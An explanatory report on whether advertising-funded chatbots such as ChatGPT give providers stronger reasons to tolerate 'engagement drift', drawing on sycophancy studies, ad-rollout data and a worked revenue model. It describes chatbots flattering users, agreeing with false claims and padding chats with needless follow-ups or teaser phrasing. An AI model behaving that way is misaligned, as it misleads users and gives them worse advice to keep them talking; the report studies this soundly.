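# Whether advertising-funded chatbots have stronger reasons to tolerate engagement drift

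## What engagement drift is and why funding might matter

A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. The best-known ones, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models, which learn to write by predicting text and are then trained further to shape how they respond. A chatbot's provider is the company that trains it, runs it and sells access to it. Providers earn money from subscribers, businesses and, more recently, advertisers. ChatGPT began showing ads in February 2026.

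Chatbots keep changing after release. Many changes make them more useful, but some only make them more agreeable or harder to leave, so people come back more often without getting better help. Changes of this second kind are engagement drift. A provider can usually undo them, but people may then use the product less, which hurts some providers more than others. This raises the question of whether a provider funded by advertising has a stronger incentive to tolerate engagement drift than one funded by subscriptions or business contracts. It could have that incentive even if everyone at the company acts in good faith.

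### How a chatbot changes after release

Retraining is the slowest way to change a chatbot. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process for ChatGPT, whose GPT-4o model received five major updates in about a year. The model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. One signal can come from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in the product, and giving it more weight reduces the influence of the others.

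Whether this pushes a model toward agreeing with people depends on whether agreeable answers score higher. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model wrote several answers to each prompt and the researchers kept the one that an automatic scorer rated highest. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual way of training on people's judgments.) Choosing from a larger batch produced more agreement with the user on prompts where the scorer tended to rate agreement higher, and less on prompts where it tended to rate agreement lower.

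Human ratings favor agreeable chatbot answers less than people often suppose. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, examined votes from Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two chatbots' answers. Users preferred the more agreeable answer in 28% of cases and the less agreeable one in 20%; in the rest, the two were equally agreeable. The gap almost vanished in a dataset from paid or recruited annotators in five countries. But when the user had made a false claim about a moral or personal matter, Arena voters favored the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points, while the annotators leaned slightly against it. Thumbs-up ratings are probably closer to the Arena votes, since both record what users like in the moment.

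A provider can also change a chatbot without training it, by editing its system prompt. This is a set of instructions for the model that typically starts a conversation and that users normally do not see. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a system prompt edit on January 22, 2026 that made GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality more conversational.

Memory changes a chatbot's behavior even when the model and its instructions stay the same. Many chatbots store facts about a user and add them to later conversations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sent the same messages to 14 models, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the supposed sender. The profile made all 14 more likely to agree when they should have objected. The increase averaged 7 percentage points and ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The people were synthetic, so the figures show how sensitive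 the models are to a profile, not how often this happens in real use.

The plainest reason such changes can escape notice is that standard tests measure other things. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to sound warmer. The models' error rate on factual and medical questions rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points, but all except one small model did as well as before on common tests of knowledge, mathematics and refusal of harmful requests. Providers also commonly run A/B tests, in which they give randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compare how those users behave. At OpenAI, these tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Engagement drift improves these measures, so an A/B test can make it look like a success.

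Ordinary mistakes can also last for weeks. In January 2026 OpenAI unintentionally shortened the time that GPT-5.2 spent reasoning in one of its settings, and restored it 25 days later. The error was unrelated to flattery, but it lasted that long in one of the most closely watched products in the world.

### What counts as engagement drift

Engagement is how much people use a product, measured in messages, minutes, sessions or days of use. Retention is the share of users who still use it after a given time, and churn is the share of users or subscribers who leave in a given period. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users in ways that make its answers less accurate or its advice worse, so agreeing with a user who is right doesn't count.

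**Engagement drift** is a change in a deployed chatbot's behavior that raises engagement or retention without a matching gain for users, whether or not anyone intended it. **Tolerating drift** means leaving it in place, delaying its correction or correcting it only in part, after the provider could have known of it. This includes a provider that could have found the drift but never looked.

Research on manipulative design has a related concept, attention-capturing patterns. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) adopts a definition of these as patterns that maximize time, visits or interactions against a person's will. Engagement drift is broader because it can include flattery that users welcome or that nobody designed.

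The "matching gain" is hard to establish. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, report how the company Slingshot AI tuned the system prompt of Ash, a mental-health chatbot, through eight rounds of A/B tests on real users. In each round, the company chose the version that brought the most people back the next day. They defend next-day retention as a stand-in for benefit partly because heavier users of Ash also show more improvement on a depression questionnaire. But that is an association, and people who are getting better may be more likely to keep using Ash. Retention can rise whether or not users gain anything, so somebody has to measure the gain separately.

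Four cases show where the definition draws its lines.

A warmer tone that users value and that doesn't reduce accuracy is not engagement drift. People use the chatbot more because they like it better, and nothing else gets worse. But it is hard to know that nothing else got worse. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of their models to sound cold, using the same conversations, and accuracy mostly held up or improved, which suggests that warmth itself made the warm models less accurate. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained models on similar conversations without changing the tone, and these models lost about as much accuracy as the warm versions, or more. When the training examples resembled the test questions, a warm version of Llama, Meta's open model, lost almost nothing in mathematics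 and truthfulness. But on a test of whether a model stays honest under pressure, the same warm model's score fell from 0.50 to 0.27, and the warm versions of two other models also scored lower. Models that learned to vary their tone with the task did better on this test. A harmless warm tone therefore looks attainable, but a provider has to check that it is harmless.

The central case of engagement drift is flattery that brings people back but gives them worse advice. Ash came close to this in the fourth round of tests, when Zhu and colleagues found sycophancy in 13.8% of the messages from one candidate version, against 2.7% for the version then in use. The candidate's retention was acceptable, but the company's rules barred any version that did worse on sycophancy, so it went no further.

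Whether users enjoy or recognize flattery does not settle whether it is good for them. In the interviews and focus groups of *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), people who recognized that a chatbot was flattering them still felt drawn to the flattery. But Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, read thousands of Reddit posts and found that people dealing with trauma or isolation often sought affirmation. Comfort is a real benefit and need not come with bad advice, so Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) score the two separately in *FIGS*. In their running example, a team lead is angry at a colleague who missed a deadline. A chatbot can acknowledge the anger and still say that a missed deadline does not prove bad intent.

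*Needless follow-up questions that lengthen chats* are also engagement drift, though a milder kind. A question that clears up an ambiguous request isn't needless, because it saves the user time. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) uses the term "interaction padding" for wordy answers and excessive follow-ups. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) offers a usable test, which is whether the chatbot extends the conversation or invites the user to return beyond what they asked for, such as by holding back information it could have given at once. Some of the Reddit users in the study by Noshin and colleagues thought the stock closing offer, "Would you like me to...", was meant to keep them talking. In March 2026 OpenAI reduced what it called teaser-style phrasing in GPT-5.3 Instant, including lines such as "You'll never believe…".

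An answer slanted toward a sponsor is a different problem from engagement drift. The advertiser pays for what the answer contains, and the slant may do nothing for engagement or even drive people away. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, define commercial influence as the change an intervention makes to the probability that the system recommends a given product, regardless of time spent in the chat. The remedies also differ. A provider could fully keep a promise of answer independence, meaning that advertisers cannot influence the chatbot's answers, while the chatbot still flatters its users. Both problems could occur in the same feature, for example if a provider sold the chatbot's follow-up questions to sponsors.

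### Three claims about advertising

This report examines the claim that ads make a chatbot provider slower to correct engagement drift once it has appeared. Critics of advertising in chatbots often conflate this with the claims that ads cause drift and that ads make a provider seek it, for instance by setting targets for time spent.

The claim that ads cause drift is the easiest to doubt, because training on feedback can produce drift without ads. OpenAI, for example, withdrew an overly flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025, more than nine months before ChatGPT carried ads. Providers can also have reasons to pursue retention that don't involve ads. Zhu and colleagues' reasons for doing so at Ash are that retention is easy to log and that a chatbot can help only people who return to it.

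The claim about correction could be true even if the other two are false. It requires only that drift sometimes occurs, by accident or otherwise, and that somebody then decides how quickly and fully to fix it. It also needs different evidence. Memos about engagement targets would help show whether a provider seeks drift. To find out whether ads slow correction, one would compare, under different kinds of funding, how long similar problems last and how much use a provider is willing to lose to fix them.

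### Three ways of paying for a chatbot

A provider funded by advertising gives the chatbot away or sells it cheaply, and charges advertisers per view or per click for space near the answers. Each further conversation is another chance to show an ad.

With a **subscription**, the user pays a fixed fee, usually monthly, however many messages they send. An extra message brings in no revenue and adds to the serving cost, which is what the provider spends on computing to answer it. But a subscriber who loses interest may cancel.

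Under an enterprise contract, a business pays for its employees' access to a model or for the use of a model inside its own products, and is charged per person or by the amount of computing used. The buyer is often not the person chatting with the model, and the buyer has reason to judge the product by the work it gets done.

One company can use all three kinds of revenue. Qiu and Mei note that, as of May 2026, OpenAI was testing ads on ChatGPT's free version and its low-priced Go plan, but not on its other paid plans. The comparison is therefore between kinds of revenue rather than companies, and a provider with a mixture will have several incentives at once.

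### The argument in five premises

The case that advertising gives a provider stronger reasons to tolerate drift runs as follows.

1. Advertising revenue rises with use.
2. Drift toward agreeableness raises use.
3. The provider can detect such drift and correct it, at a cost in use.
4. That cost weighs more under advertising than under subscriptions or enterprise contracts.
5. Opposing pressures do not cancel the difference.

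Advertisers pay per view or per click, so ad revenue should rise with use. But each extra conversation also costs money to serve, and it may come at a moment when no advertiser wants to appear.

It is much less certain that agreeableness raises use. In the fifth round of tests at Ash, a mental-health chatbot, Zhu and colleagues saw next-day retention rise by 5.1% with a version labeled "Honest over agreeable", or by 2.6% after a statistical correction for the luck that helps any winning version. If honesty keeps users, correcting drift would not drive them away, and no provider has a reason to delay it, however it is funded. One round of tests at one chatbot cannot settle this, but it shows that the premise needs evidence.

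Detection looks feasible, given that a small company routinely screened each candidate version for sycophancy. Correction is harder to judge. OpenAI has rewritten a system prompt overnight and restored an older model in about a day, so a provider can move fast when it has a good version to go back to. When it has none, the task is harder. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) points out that sycophancy has no single cause to fix, because it comes from training data, context and the wording of the question together. A fix can also overshoot. Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight widely used models and found that they gave in to users under sustained pressure, or turned cold and dismissive when told to put accuracy first. Delay alone therefore proves little about motive, since it may mean that the provider is still looking for a fix that does not make things worse.

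The comparison depends on the premise that each message costs the provider money to answer. Suppose an A/B test shows that a corrected version gives better advice and that people send 3% fewer messages to it. An advertising-funded provider loses places to show ads. A subscription provider collects the same fees and spends less on computing, unless the drop in messages means that people are about to cancel. A subscription provider that fears cancellations may therefore tolerate drift that keeps subscribers attached, even though it gains nothing from drift that only makes chats longer. Under an enterprise contract, the provider loses some revenue if it bills by the amount of computing and none if it bills per employee.

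The last premise requires only that bad publicity, lawsuits, competitors and employees' own convictions do not fully offset the difference in incentives at an advertising-funded provider. They might fully offset it, because such a provider faces some particular pressures. Advertisers can pull their money from a product that embarrasses them, and users who pay nothing can leave without canceling a subscription.

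## Which chatbot providers have moved toward advertising

OpenAI sells ads next to AI answers in ChatGPT, as do Microsoft in its Copilot chatbot and Google in its search engine. Meta may use what people tell its chatbot to choose the ads they see on its other services, while Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of ads. Even at OpenAI, which has moved fastest, ads bring in only about 5% of revenue.

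### OpenAI's rollout

In 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called ads a "last resort", but by late 2025 the company was developing them. Altman halted that work with an internal "code red" order on December 2, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT ads finally leave the US*. OpenAI announced on January 16, 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT, and the test began in the United States on February 9.

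ChatGPT's ads reached 89 countries within nine months. Most of the dates below come from three OpenAI announcements, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) and *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The April dates come from the news site The Keyword, and the September count comes from Rijo's *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate* (2026).

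| Date in 2026 | Where ChatGPT ads were available |
|---|---|
| February 9 | United States |
| April 16–17 | Canada, Australia and New Zealand added |
| By August 11 | United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea added |
| Late August | 31 European countries added, including Germany, France, Spain and Italy |
| September 24 | 63 countries in all |
| October 21 | 89 countries in all |

OpenAI still limits ads to adults on the free version and the Go plan. Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’* reported in May that ads in the United States can also reach people who use ChatGPT without logging in. OpenAI excludes accounts if the user says they are under 18 or its software predicts that they are.

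People who don't want ads can upgrade to OpenAI's more expensive plans, Plus or Pro. When the test began, free users could also turn ads off in exchange for fewer free messages a day.

ChatGPT's standard ad appears below an answer and is labeled as sponsored. It includes the advertiser's name and logo, a headline, a short text and an image. In October OpenAI introduced a second, more visual format. *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (OpenAI, 2026) shows this format on screen while ChatGPT generates an image, and *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026) describes it as advertising in the processing time between prompts.

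OpenAI has also widened what advertisers can promote. In February it kept ads away from sensitive topics such as health, mental health and politics. By August it allowed some health and finance ads and had changed its advertising rules four times since March, according to Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*.

### Prices and revenue

At launch, advertisers paid $60 per thousand views and had to commit at least $200,000, which limited the test to large companies. In May, OpenAI opened a self-service system to US advertisers of all sizes and began selling ads by the click.

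OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that by the end of August, most campaigns were paying for clicks or aiming at outcomes such as purchases. The company's advertiser guide, *Ads in ChatGPT*, suggests a starting maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click. At those prices, 12 to 20 clicks cost as much as a thousand views did in February. Advertisers who want purchases can have OpenAI's system look for likely buyers and still pay by the click, whether or not the person buys.

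This shift is relevant to the first premise, that advertising revenue rises with use. Advertisers who pay per view pay for every conversation in which their ad appears, but those who pay per click pay only when a user leaves the chat for their site, which a long and pleasant conversation may not lead to.

ChatGPT's annualized ad revenue, which scales revenue from a recent period up to a full year, passed $100 million within six weeks of the ads' launch and had reached $1 billion by August 31. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, put it at $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, November 30, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The $3 billion rate may not last, because Cyber Monday is one of the busiest days of the year for advertisers.

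OpenAI's total annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports. Ads therefore made up about 4% of revenue at the pre-holiday rate and 6% at the Cyber Monday rate. Subscriptions and sales to businesses and developers still bring in most of the revenue, so a decision that cost OpenAI some ad revenue would barely change its total today.

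But ads may matter more to decisions inside the company than their share of revenue suggests. Total revenue had not grown for two months, and quarterly performance was nearly 20% below the company's projections. Ad revenue had at least doubled since August, so a manager who proposed a change that slowed it would be holding back a part of the business that was still growing.

OpenAI also plans to make its advertising business much larger. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* describes the expansion as an effort to make ads a bigger source of revenue and help cover the cost of AI. The number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October. OpenAI has said it will add more ad formats and ways to buy ads, and look for "more native ways" for businesses to interact with people inside ChatGPT.

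### How often ads appear

Ad load is the share of responses, or of sessions, that carry an ad. OpenAI doesn't report it in its announcements, so the available estimates come from outsiders who send prompts to ChatGPT or collect data from users. Several of these outsiders are companies that sell marketing services, and they count different things.

Evertune's *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses*, from the months after self-service began, covers 12 categories of prompts. The share of responses with an ad ranged from 6.7% for games to 17.8% for home and garden. In August, SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* reported ads on about a quarter of prompts with a commercial purpose. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows*, reports that by September ads appeared in 47% of video gaming chats among US desktop users.

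The gaming figure rose from 6.7% in the first of these estimates to 47% in the last, but ad load did not necessarily rise sevenfold. Evertune counted single responses, while the September figure is for whole chats, and a chat with ten responses has ten chances to include an ad. The September data do show ads becoming more common in retail conversations, so at least part of the rise is probably real.

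Advertising varies widely by the subject of the conversation and by product. SE Ranking found ads on 28.69% of healthcare prompts in ChatGPT but on 2.64% in AI Mode, Google's conversational version of search. About one in seven ChatGPT ads was unrelated to the prompt's topic. More than half were unrelated when the prompt was about relationships, or about news and politics.

SE Ranking's finding that ads can appear in conversations about relationships matters because a flattering chatbot could do harm in them, and the ads could let a provider earn money from prolonging them. The ads may earn little, however, since few people are likely to click on an ad unrelated to their question.

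### Who sees the ads

In August 2026, Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa published *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, the most detailed study of who sees the ads. They set up 91 ChatGPT accounts to represent users from neighborhoods with different incomes and racial makeups, and recorded which ads each one received. They used 335 prompts in more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. That is fewer than three ads per hundred conversations, far below the marketing companies' estimates.

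Accounts that represented poorer neighborhoods saw more ads. The odds of seeing one were about 2% lower for each additional $1,000 of median household income, which compounds to about 45% lower over a $30,000 difference. The researchers found no significant relationship with race, but they cautioned that their sample was too small to be conclusive.

They could not tell why income made a difference. Advertisers may have targeted certain areas, or the simulated accounts may have had different kinds of conversations. Simulated accounts also don't show how many ads real people see, because real people choose their own topics and build up a history that affects which ads they get. In an October 2026 article for the Brookings Institution, *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa returned to the question of who sees ads on the free and low-cost plans.

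If advertising does make OpenAI slower to correct engagement drift, the income pattern suggests that conversations with people in poorer areas would be the most affected. Among people on the free and Go plans, they may see the most ads, and they are less able to pay $20 or more a month to avoid them.

ChatGPT use has also shifted away from work. In *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, Rijo (2026) reports OpenAI data showing that work fell from 51.6% to 32.2% of requests on consumer accounts. Writing, formerly the most common use, fell to 21.4% and now ranks behind advice.

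These figures are shares, so the number of work requests may still have grown. Some people may also have moved their work to employer-paid accounts, which the consumer figures exclude. Even so, about two thirds of requests on consumer accounts now have nothing to do with work. Someone who gets a flattering answer about a spreadsheet will soon discover that it was wrong, but someone who gets one about a quarrel with a sister may never find out. Users therefore have the most trouble noticing drift in the part of ChatGPT that carries ads.

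### Google, Microsoft and Meta

Google had ads around AI answers before OpenAI did. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that Google introduced them on desktop computers in May 2025, in the AI Overviews that summarize search results, and extended them to eleven more countries by December. The ads can appear above or below the overview and, in some countries, inside it. Qiu and Mei explain that advertisers don't bid for these places separately, and that Google draws the ads from companies' existing search campaigns.

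AI Mode carries ads as well. Southern (2026), in *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics*, reports ad counts from the 2026 holiday season for AI Overviews, AI Mode and ChatGPT in five shopping categories. Google's ads were concentrated in clothing and electronics, where people often begin a purchase with a search.

Google earns most of its money from advertising but has kept ads out of the Gemini app, its chatbot, where people hold long conversations. In January 2026 it said it had no current plans for ads there, two days before OpenAI announced its own (Goldman, 2026, *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*). In May, Qiu and Mei still found no official description of an ad product in the app. Gemini would therefore count as advertising-funded in a comparison between companies, but not in one between products.

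Microsoft places ads in its chatbot, Copilot. They appear below Copilot's answer, under a line that explains how the ad relates to the conversation. Microsoft's system chooses the ad using the whole conversation in a session, not just the latest message. A longer conversation therefore gives the system more information for choosing an ad, but each additional message doesn't necessarily make the ad more valuable.

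Meta can profit from chatbot conversations without showing ads in them. It says that what people discuss with its AI may shape the ads and other content they see on its platforms, including Facebook and Instagram. Meta AI also has a shopping mode that helps people find products. As of May, Meta had not disclosed any paid placement in the chats.

Conversations with Meta AI can influence the ads users see on Meta's other apps, which complicates the comparison between kinds of funding. A user who tells Meta AI about a planned kitchen renovation may see ads for tiles on Instagram that evening. The conversation helped sell an ad, but a measure of ad load in Meta AI would not count it. Meta also has less need for any single chat to be long, since one sentence about the renovation may be enough to target the ad.

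### Perplexity and xAI

Perplexity, which combines a chatbot with web search, was early to try advertising. In late 2024 it began selling sponsored follow-up questions, which appeared beneath an answer and invited the user to ask about a brand. It later phased them out over concerns that ads would make users distrust its answers. People in the United States can now buy products through Perplexity, but Qiu and Mei note that the company says advertisers can't pay to have their products listed. Its retreat from ads shows that a provider can decide the loss of trust outweighs the revenue, at least when the revenue is small.

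Elon Musk, who runs xAI, told advertisers in August 2025 that they would be able to pay to appear in suggestions from its chatbot, Grok. Nine months later, Qiu and Mei found no official documentation of such a product.

### Anthropic's refusal and OpenAI's reply

In February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude would stay free of ads. The promise rules out sponsored links next to conversations, advertiser influence on Claude's answers and product placements that the user didn't ask for.

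Anthropic argued that ads would be out of place in Claude because people discuss private and painful matters with it. It also objected to the incentives that ads create, giving the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads can simply look into the causes, while one funded by ads has a reason to consider whether the conversation could lead to a sale.

Anthropic's third reason was that even ads kept entirely separate from the answers would reward a company for getting people to spend more time with the chatbot and return more often, although the most useful conversation may be a short one. This is close to the argument in the five premises, and it partly applies to Anthropic too, because the company has a reason to keep subscribers from cancelling.

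Anthropic benefits commercially from the contrast with chatbots that carry ads. It earns its money from subscriptions and business contracts, so it gave up no existing revenue by refusing ads, and it promoted the decision in Super Bowl commercials. That is a reason to check its argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. Later management could also reverse the policy, and would be more tempted to if ads became very profitable for competitors.

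Altman replied that Anthropic sells an expensive product to rich people, while OpenAI wants to serve the billions who can't pay for a subscription. OpenAI makes the same case in its announcements, saying that ads help pay for the expensive computing needed to keep the free version and Go fast and reliable. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, so even a small improvement in the free version reaches many people.

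The claim is plausible, but the published figures don't show how much free access the ads pay for. At a rate of $3 billion a year, ads bring in about $2.50 a year per weekly user, counting subscribers and people in countries without ads. OpenAI also offered ChatGPT free for more than three years before it sold any ads, using money from investors and subscribers. Ads are therefore one way to pay for free access, and they may become more important if investors grow less willing to cover losses.

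Anthropic and OpenAI could both be right. Ads may pay for access that many people value and also make it more costly for a provider to correct a chatbot that keeps people talking. OpenAI's reply is a reason to accept the second effect, if it exists, but not evidence against it. Giving up ads would also hurt people, mainly those who now use ChatGPT for free.

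## How much extra use is worth under each business model

Even an ad business as small as OpenAI's can change whether engagement drift is profitable, because that depends on how much more a provider earns when a user sends one more message or stays one more month. That amount differs between ads, subscriptions and business contracts.

### The gain from tolerating drift

Suppose a provider discovers that an update has made its chatbot more agreeable and that people use it more as a result. If the provider leaves the update in place for another month, its gain per user is

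**G = n(r − c) + sV**

- n is the number of extra messages the user sends that month.
- r is the revenue from one message, such as ad revenue.
- c is the serving cost of one message.
- s is the rise in the chance that the user is still there the next month.
- V is the value of a user who stays, meaning all the revenue the provider expects from that person afterwards, minus the cost of serving them.

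The provider profits from tolerating the drift if G, multiplied by the number of users, exceeds the expected loss from harm, lawsuits and users who leave because the drift annoyed or harmed them. An expected loss is the size of a loss times its probability, so a 1% chance of paying $1 billion counts as $10 million. Correcting drift also takes engineering work, but that costs about the same however the provider earns its money.

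Drift toward needless follow-up questions mostly raises n, while drift toward flattery that makes someone attached to the chatbot mostly raises s. A change can also raise one and lower the other. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) gives the example of an app that switches to extremely addictive content. Its sessions get longer, but people start fewer of them because the content also repels them.

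Extra messages are easier to measure than extra retention. An A/B test can detect extra messages within days, but a provider needs roughly 190,000 subscribers in each group to reliably detect a fall in monthly churn from 5.0% to 4.8%. OpenAI has enough users for that, but a small company could profit from drift without being able to detect the gain in its data.

### What the customer pays for

OpenAI describes advertising as one of four sources of revenue, alongside consumer subscriptions, enterprise products and usage-based (or metered) access for developers, who pay for the amount of computing they use.

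| Source of revenue | What an extra message earns (r) | What a retained user is worth (V) | Who can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ads | A chance of a paid view or click | Future ad revenue, less serving cost | Users and advertisers |
| Flat subscription | Nothing | Future fees, less serving cost | Subscribers |
| Metered access | The price of the computing | Future bills, less serving cost | Customers who watch their bills |
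| Enterprise contract, priced per employee | Nothing | That employee's share of future contract fees, less serving cost | The employer, with all its employees |

A high V makes drift both more tempting and riskier for the provider. A subscriber who pays $20 a month may be worth hundreds of dollars over time, so the provider has a strong reason to keep that person attached, but also loses a lot if the person learns of the flattery and quits. The provider has little to gain or lose from a free user who sees few ads.

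Legal risk depends less on how a chatbot is funded. Someone who follows dangerous advice can sue whether or not they paid for it, so the expected legal loss per user should be similar. A free product reaches more people, so its total legal risk is higher. An ad-funded product also risks losing advertisers.

Flattering users does less to retain enterprise customers, since the buyer is often not the user. But an employer that judges a chatbot by how often its staff use it may see the extra use from engagement drift as a sign that the money was well spent.

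### A worked example

Public figures and a few assumptions give an illustrative estimate of what ChatGPT earns from ads per message. At the end of August 2026, its ads were earning $1 billion a year and it had more than 1 billion weekly users, or about $1 per user per year. *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, an article from the United Nations University, reports that in mid-2025 ChatGPT had over 700 million weekly users and received more than 2.5 billion messages a day. That is about 1,300 messages per user per year, so each message earned about 0.08 cents.

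That figure could be too high or too low. People may now send more messages than in 2025, which would lower the revenue from each. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that users send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at first. But many people see no ads. If only half of all messages came from people who could see ads, each of those messages would have earned about 0.15 cents.

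An extra message probably brings in less ad revenue than an average one. Advertisers have limited budgets, so if people chat more, the same money may be spread over more conversations. And a twentieth message about the same problem may not lead to any new ads.

Serving cost is harder to estimate because providers rarely publish it. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (Rosendo-Rios and Shukla, 2026) cites a 2024 estimate that one chatbot query uses as much electricity as a lightbulb does in 20 minutes. For a 10-watt bulb and electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that comes to about 0.03 cents per query. Computing hardware adds to the cost, while more efficient models have lowered it since 2024. A round figure of 0.2 cents per message is good enough for illustration, though a long answer from a reasoning model could cost far more.

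On that assumption, ads covered less than half of the serving cost in August. The $3 billion annual rate that EconoTimes reported after Cyber Monday works out to 0.19 cents per message for 1.2 billion users, almost exactly the assumed cost. If serving a message costs 0.1 cents, ads began to cover the cost when their revenue reached about $1.6 billion a year. If it costs 0.5 cents, ad revenue would need to reach almost $8 billion a year.

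Ad revenue could grow far beyond that. In July, MediaPost's *How Do You Top $100B In Ad Revenue* (2026) reported a projection by NewStreet Research that ChatGPT's ads would earn more than $100 billion in less than four years. However, TechSpot's *OpenAI's ambitious ad revenue goals look like AI-generated money, analysis says* (2026) describes an analysis by the research firm Emarketer that casts doubt on OpenAI's own targets. With $100 billion a year and 2 billion users, ads would earn $50 per user per year, or about 4 cents per message, which is about 20 times the assumed serving cost.

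If a subscription costs $20 a month and 5.0% of subscribers cancel each month, the average subscriber stays for 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 months. If drift lowers the cancellation rate to 4.8%, the average stay rises to 20.83 months. The extra 0.83 months are worth about $17 in fees per subscriber, before subtracting the cost of providing the service.

The table shows the formula's results for one month of drift, assuming that drift raises messages by 3% and lowers monthly churn from 5.0% to 4.8% for every kind of user.

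| User | Gain from extra messages | Gain from retention | Total per user per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free, no ads | −0.7 cents | −0.9 cents | −1.6 cents |
| Free, ads at the August rate | −0.4 cents | −0.6 cents | −1.0 cents |
| Free, ads at the rate after Cyber Monday | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 |
| Free, ads at $100 billion a year | +12 cents | +16 cents | +28 cents |
| $20 subscriber | −0.7 cents | +82 cents | +82 cents |

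Ads can make a free user's extra messages profitable instead of costing the provider money. A provider that corrects drift in its free version saves a little money if it has no ads, but with a large ad business it would give up 28 cents per user per month, or about $560 million a month across 2 billion users. This difference is the strongest support in these numbers for the premise that losing use matters more under advertising.

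Subscriptions, however, already reward retention. In this example's subscriber row, a subscriber who stays longer is worth almost three times as much to the provider as a free user in the $100 billion scenario. Ads would still matter more in total if free users outnumbered subscribers by more than three to one, as they do at ChatGPT.

The comparison therefore depends on the kind of drift. Padding that only lengthens chats can increase advertising revenue but not subscription revenue. Flattery that keeps people from leaving can increase both, and earns the subscription provider more per person. ChatGPT's Go plan combines the two incentives, since its users pay a monthly fee and also see ads.

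Losing even a few users can cancel the gain from longer chats. In the $100 billion scenario, a free user is worth about $80 in future ad revenue after serving cost, and the extra messages bring in 12 cents a month. If the drift drove away one user in 700 each month, the provider would lose about as much as it gained. Padding that irritates people is therefore a poor choice even for a company that sells ads. Flattery is more likely to be profitable, because people who enjoy it have less reason to leave.

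The table suggests that, at the ad rates of late 2026, ads give OpenAI almost no reason to want more messages from free users. But V depends on what a provider expects to earn later. If OpenAI expects its ad revenue per user to grow many times over, keeping a free user today is already worth much more than that user's current ads.

### Four hard cases

Some ways of paying for a chatbot, such as advertising that pays only when somebody buys, don't fit neatly into the comparison. A provider paid this way earns from users who intend to buy, and gains little from time spent on anything else. Payment by the click, which now covers much of ChatGPT's advertising, already works partly like this. At $4 a click, the middle of the range OpenAI suggests for starting bids, $1 per user per year is one click every four years. Almost every message earns nothing, and a message comparing running shoes is far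 more likely to earn something than one about a family quarrel.

This kind of payment weakens the reason to lengthen chats, but leaves two other reasons to tolerate drift. Retention is still valuable, because someone who talks to ChatGPT every evening is more likely to be using it when they need shoes. A chatbot that agrees too readily may also tell people that an unwise purchase is a good idea. More of them would then buy, even if no advertiser influenced the answer and the chat didn't get longer.

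Free users can also be valuable as future subscribers, even if they never see an ad. If one free user in 20 eventually subscribes and is then worth $400, each free user is worth $20 on average before serving cost. The monthly result for a free version without ads then changes from a loss of 1.6 cents to a gain of 2.4 cents. If only one in 50 subscribes, the version roughly breaks even. Rosendo-Rios and Shukla cite a 2025 estimate that fewer than 2% of ChatGPT's users were paying subscribers, so the realistic result could be either a gain or a loss.

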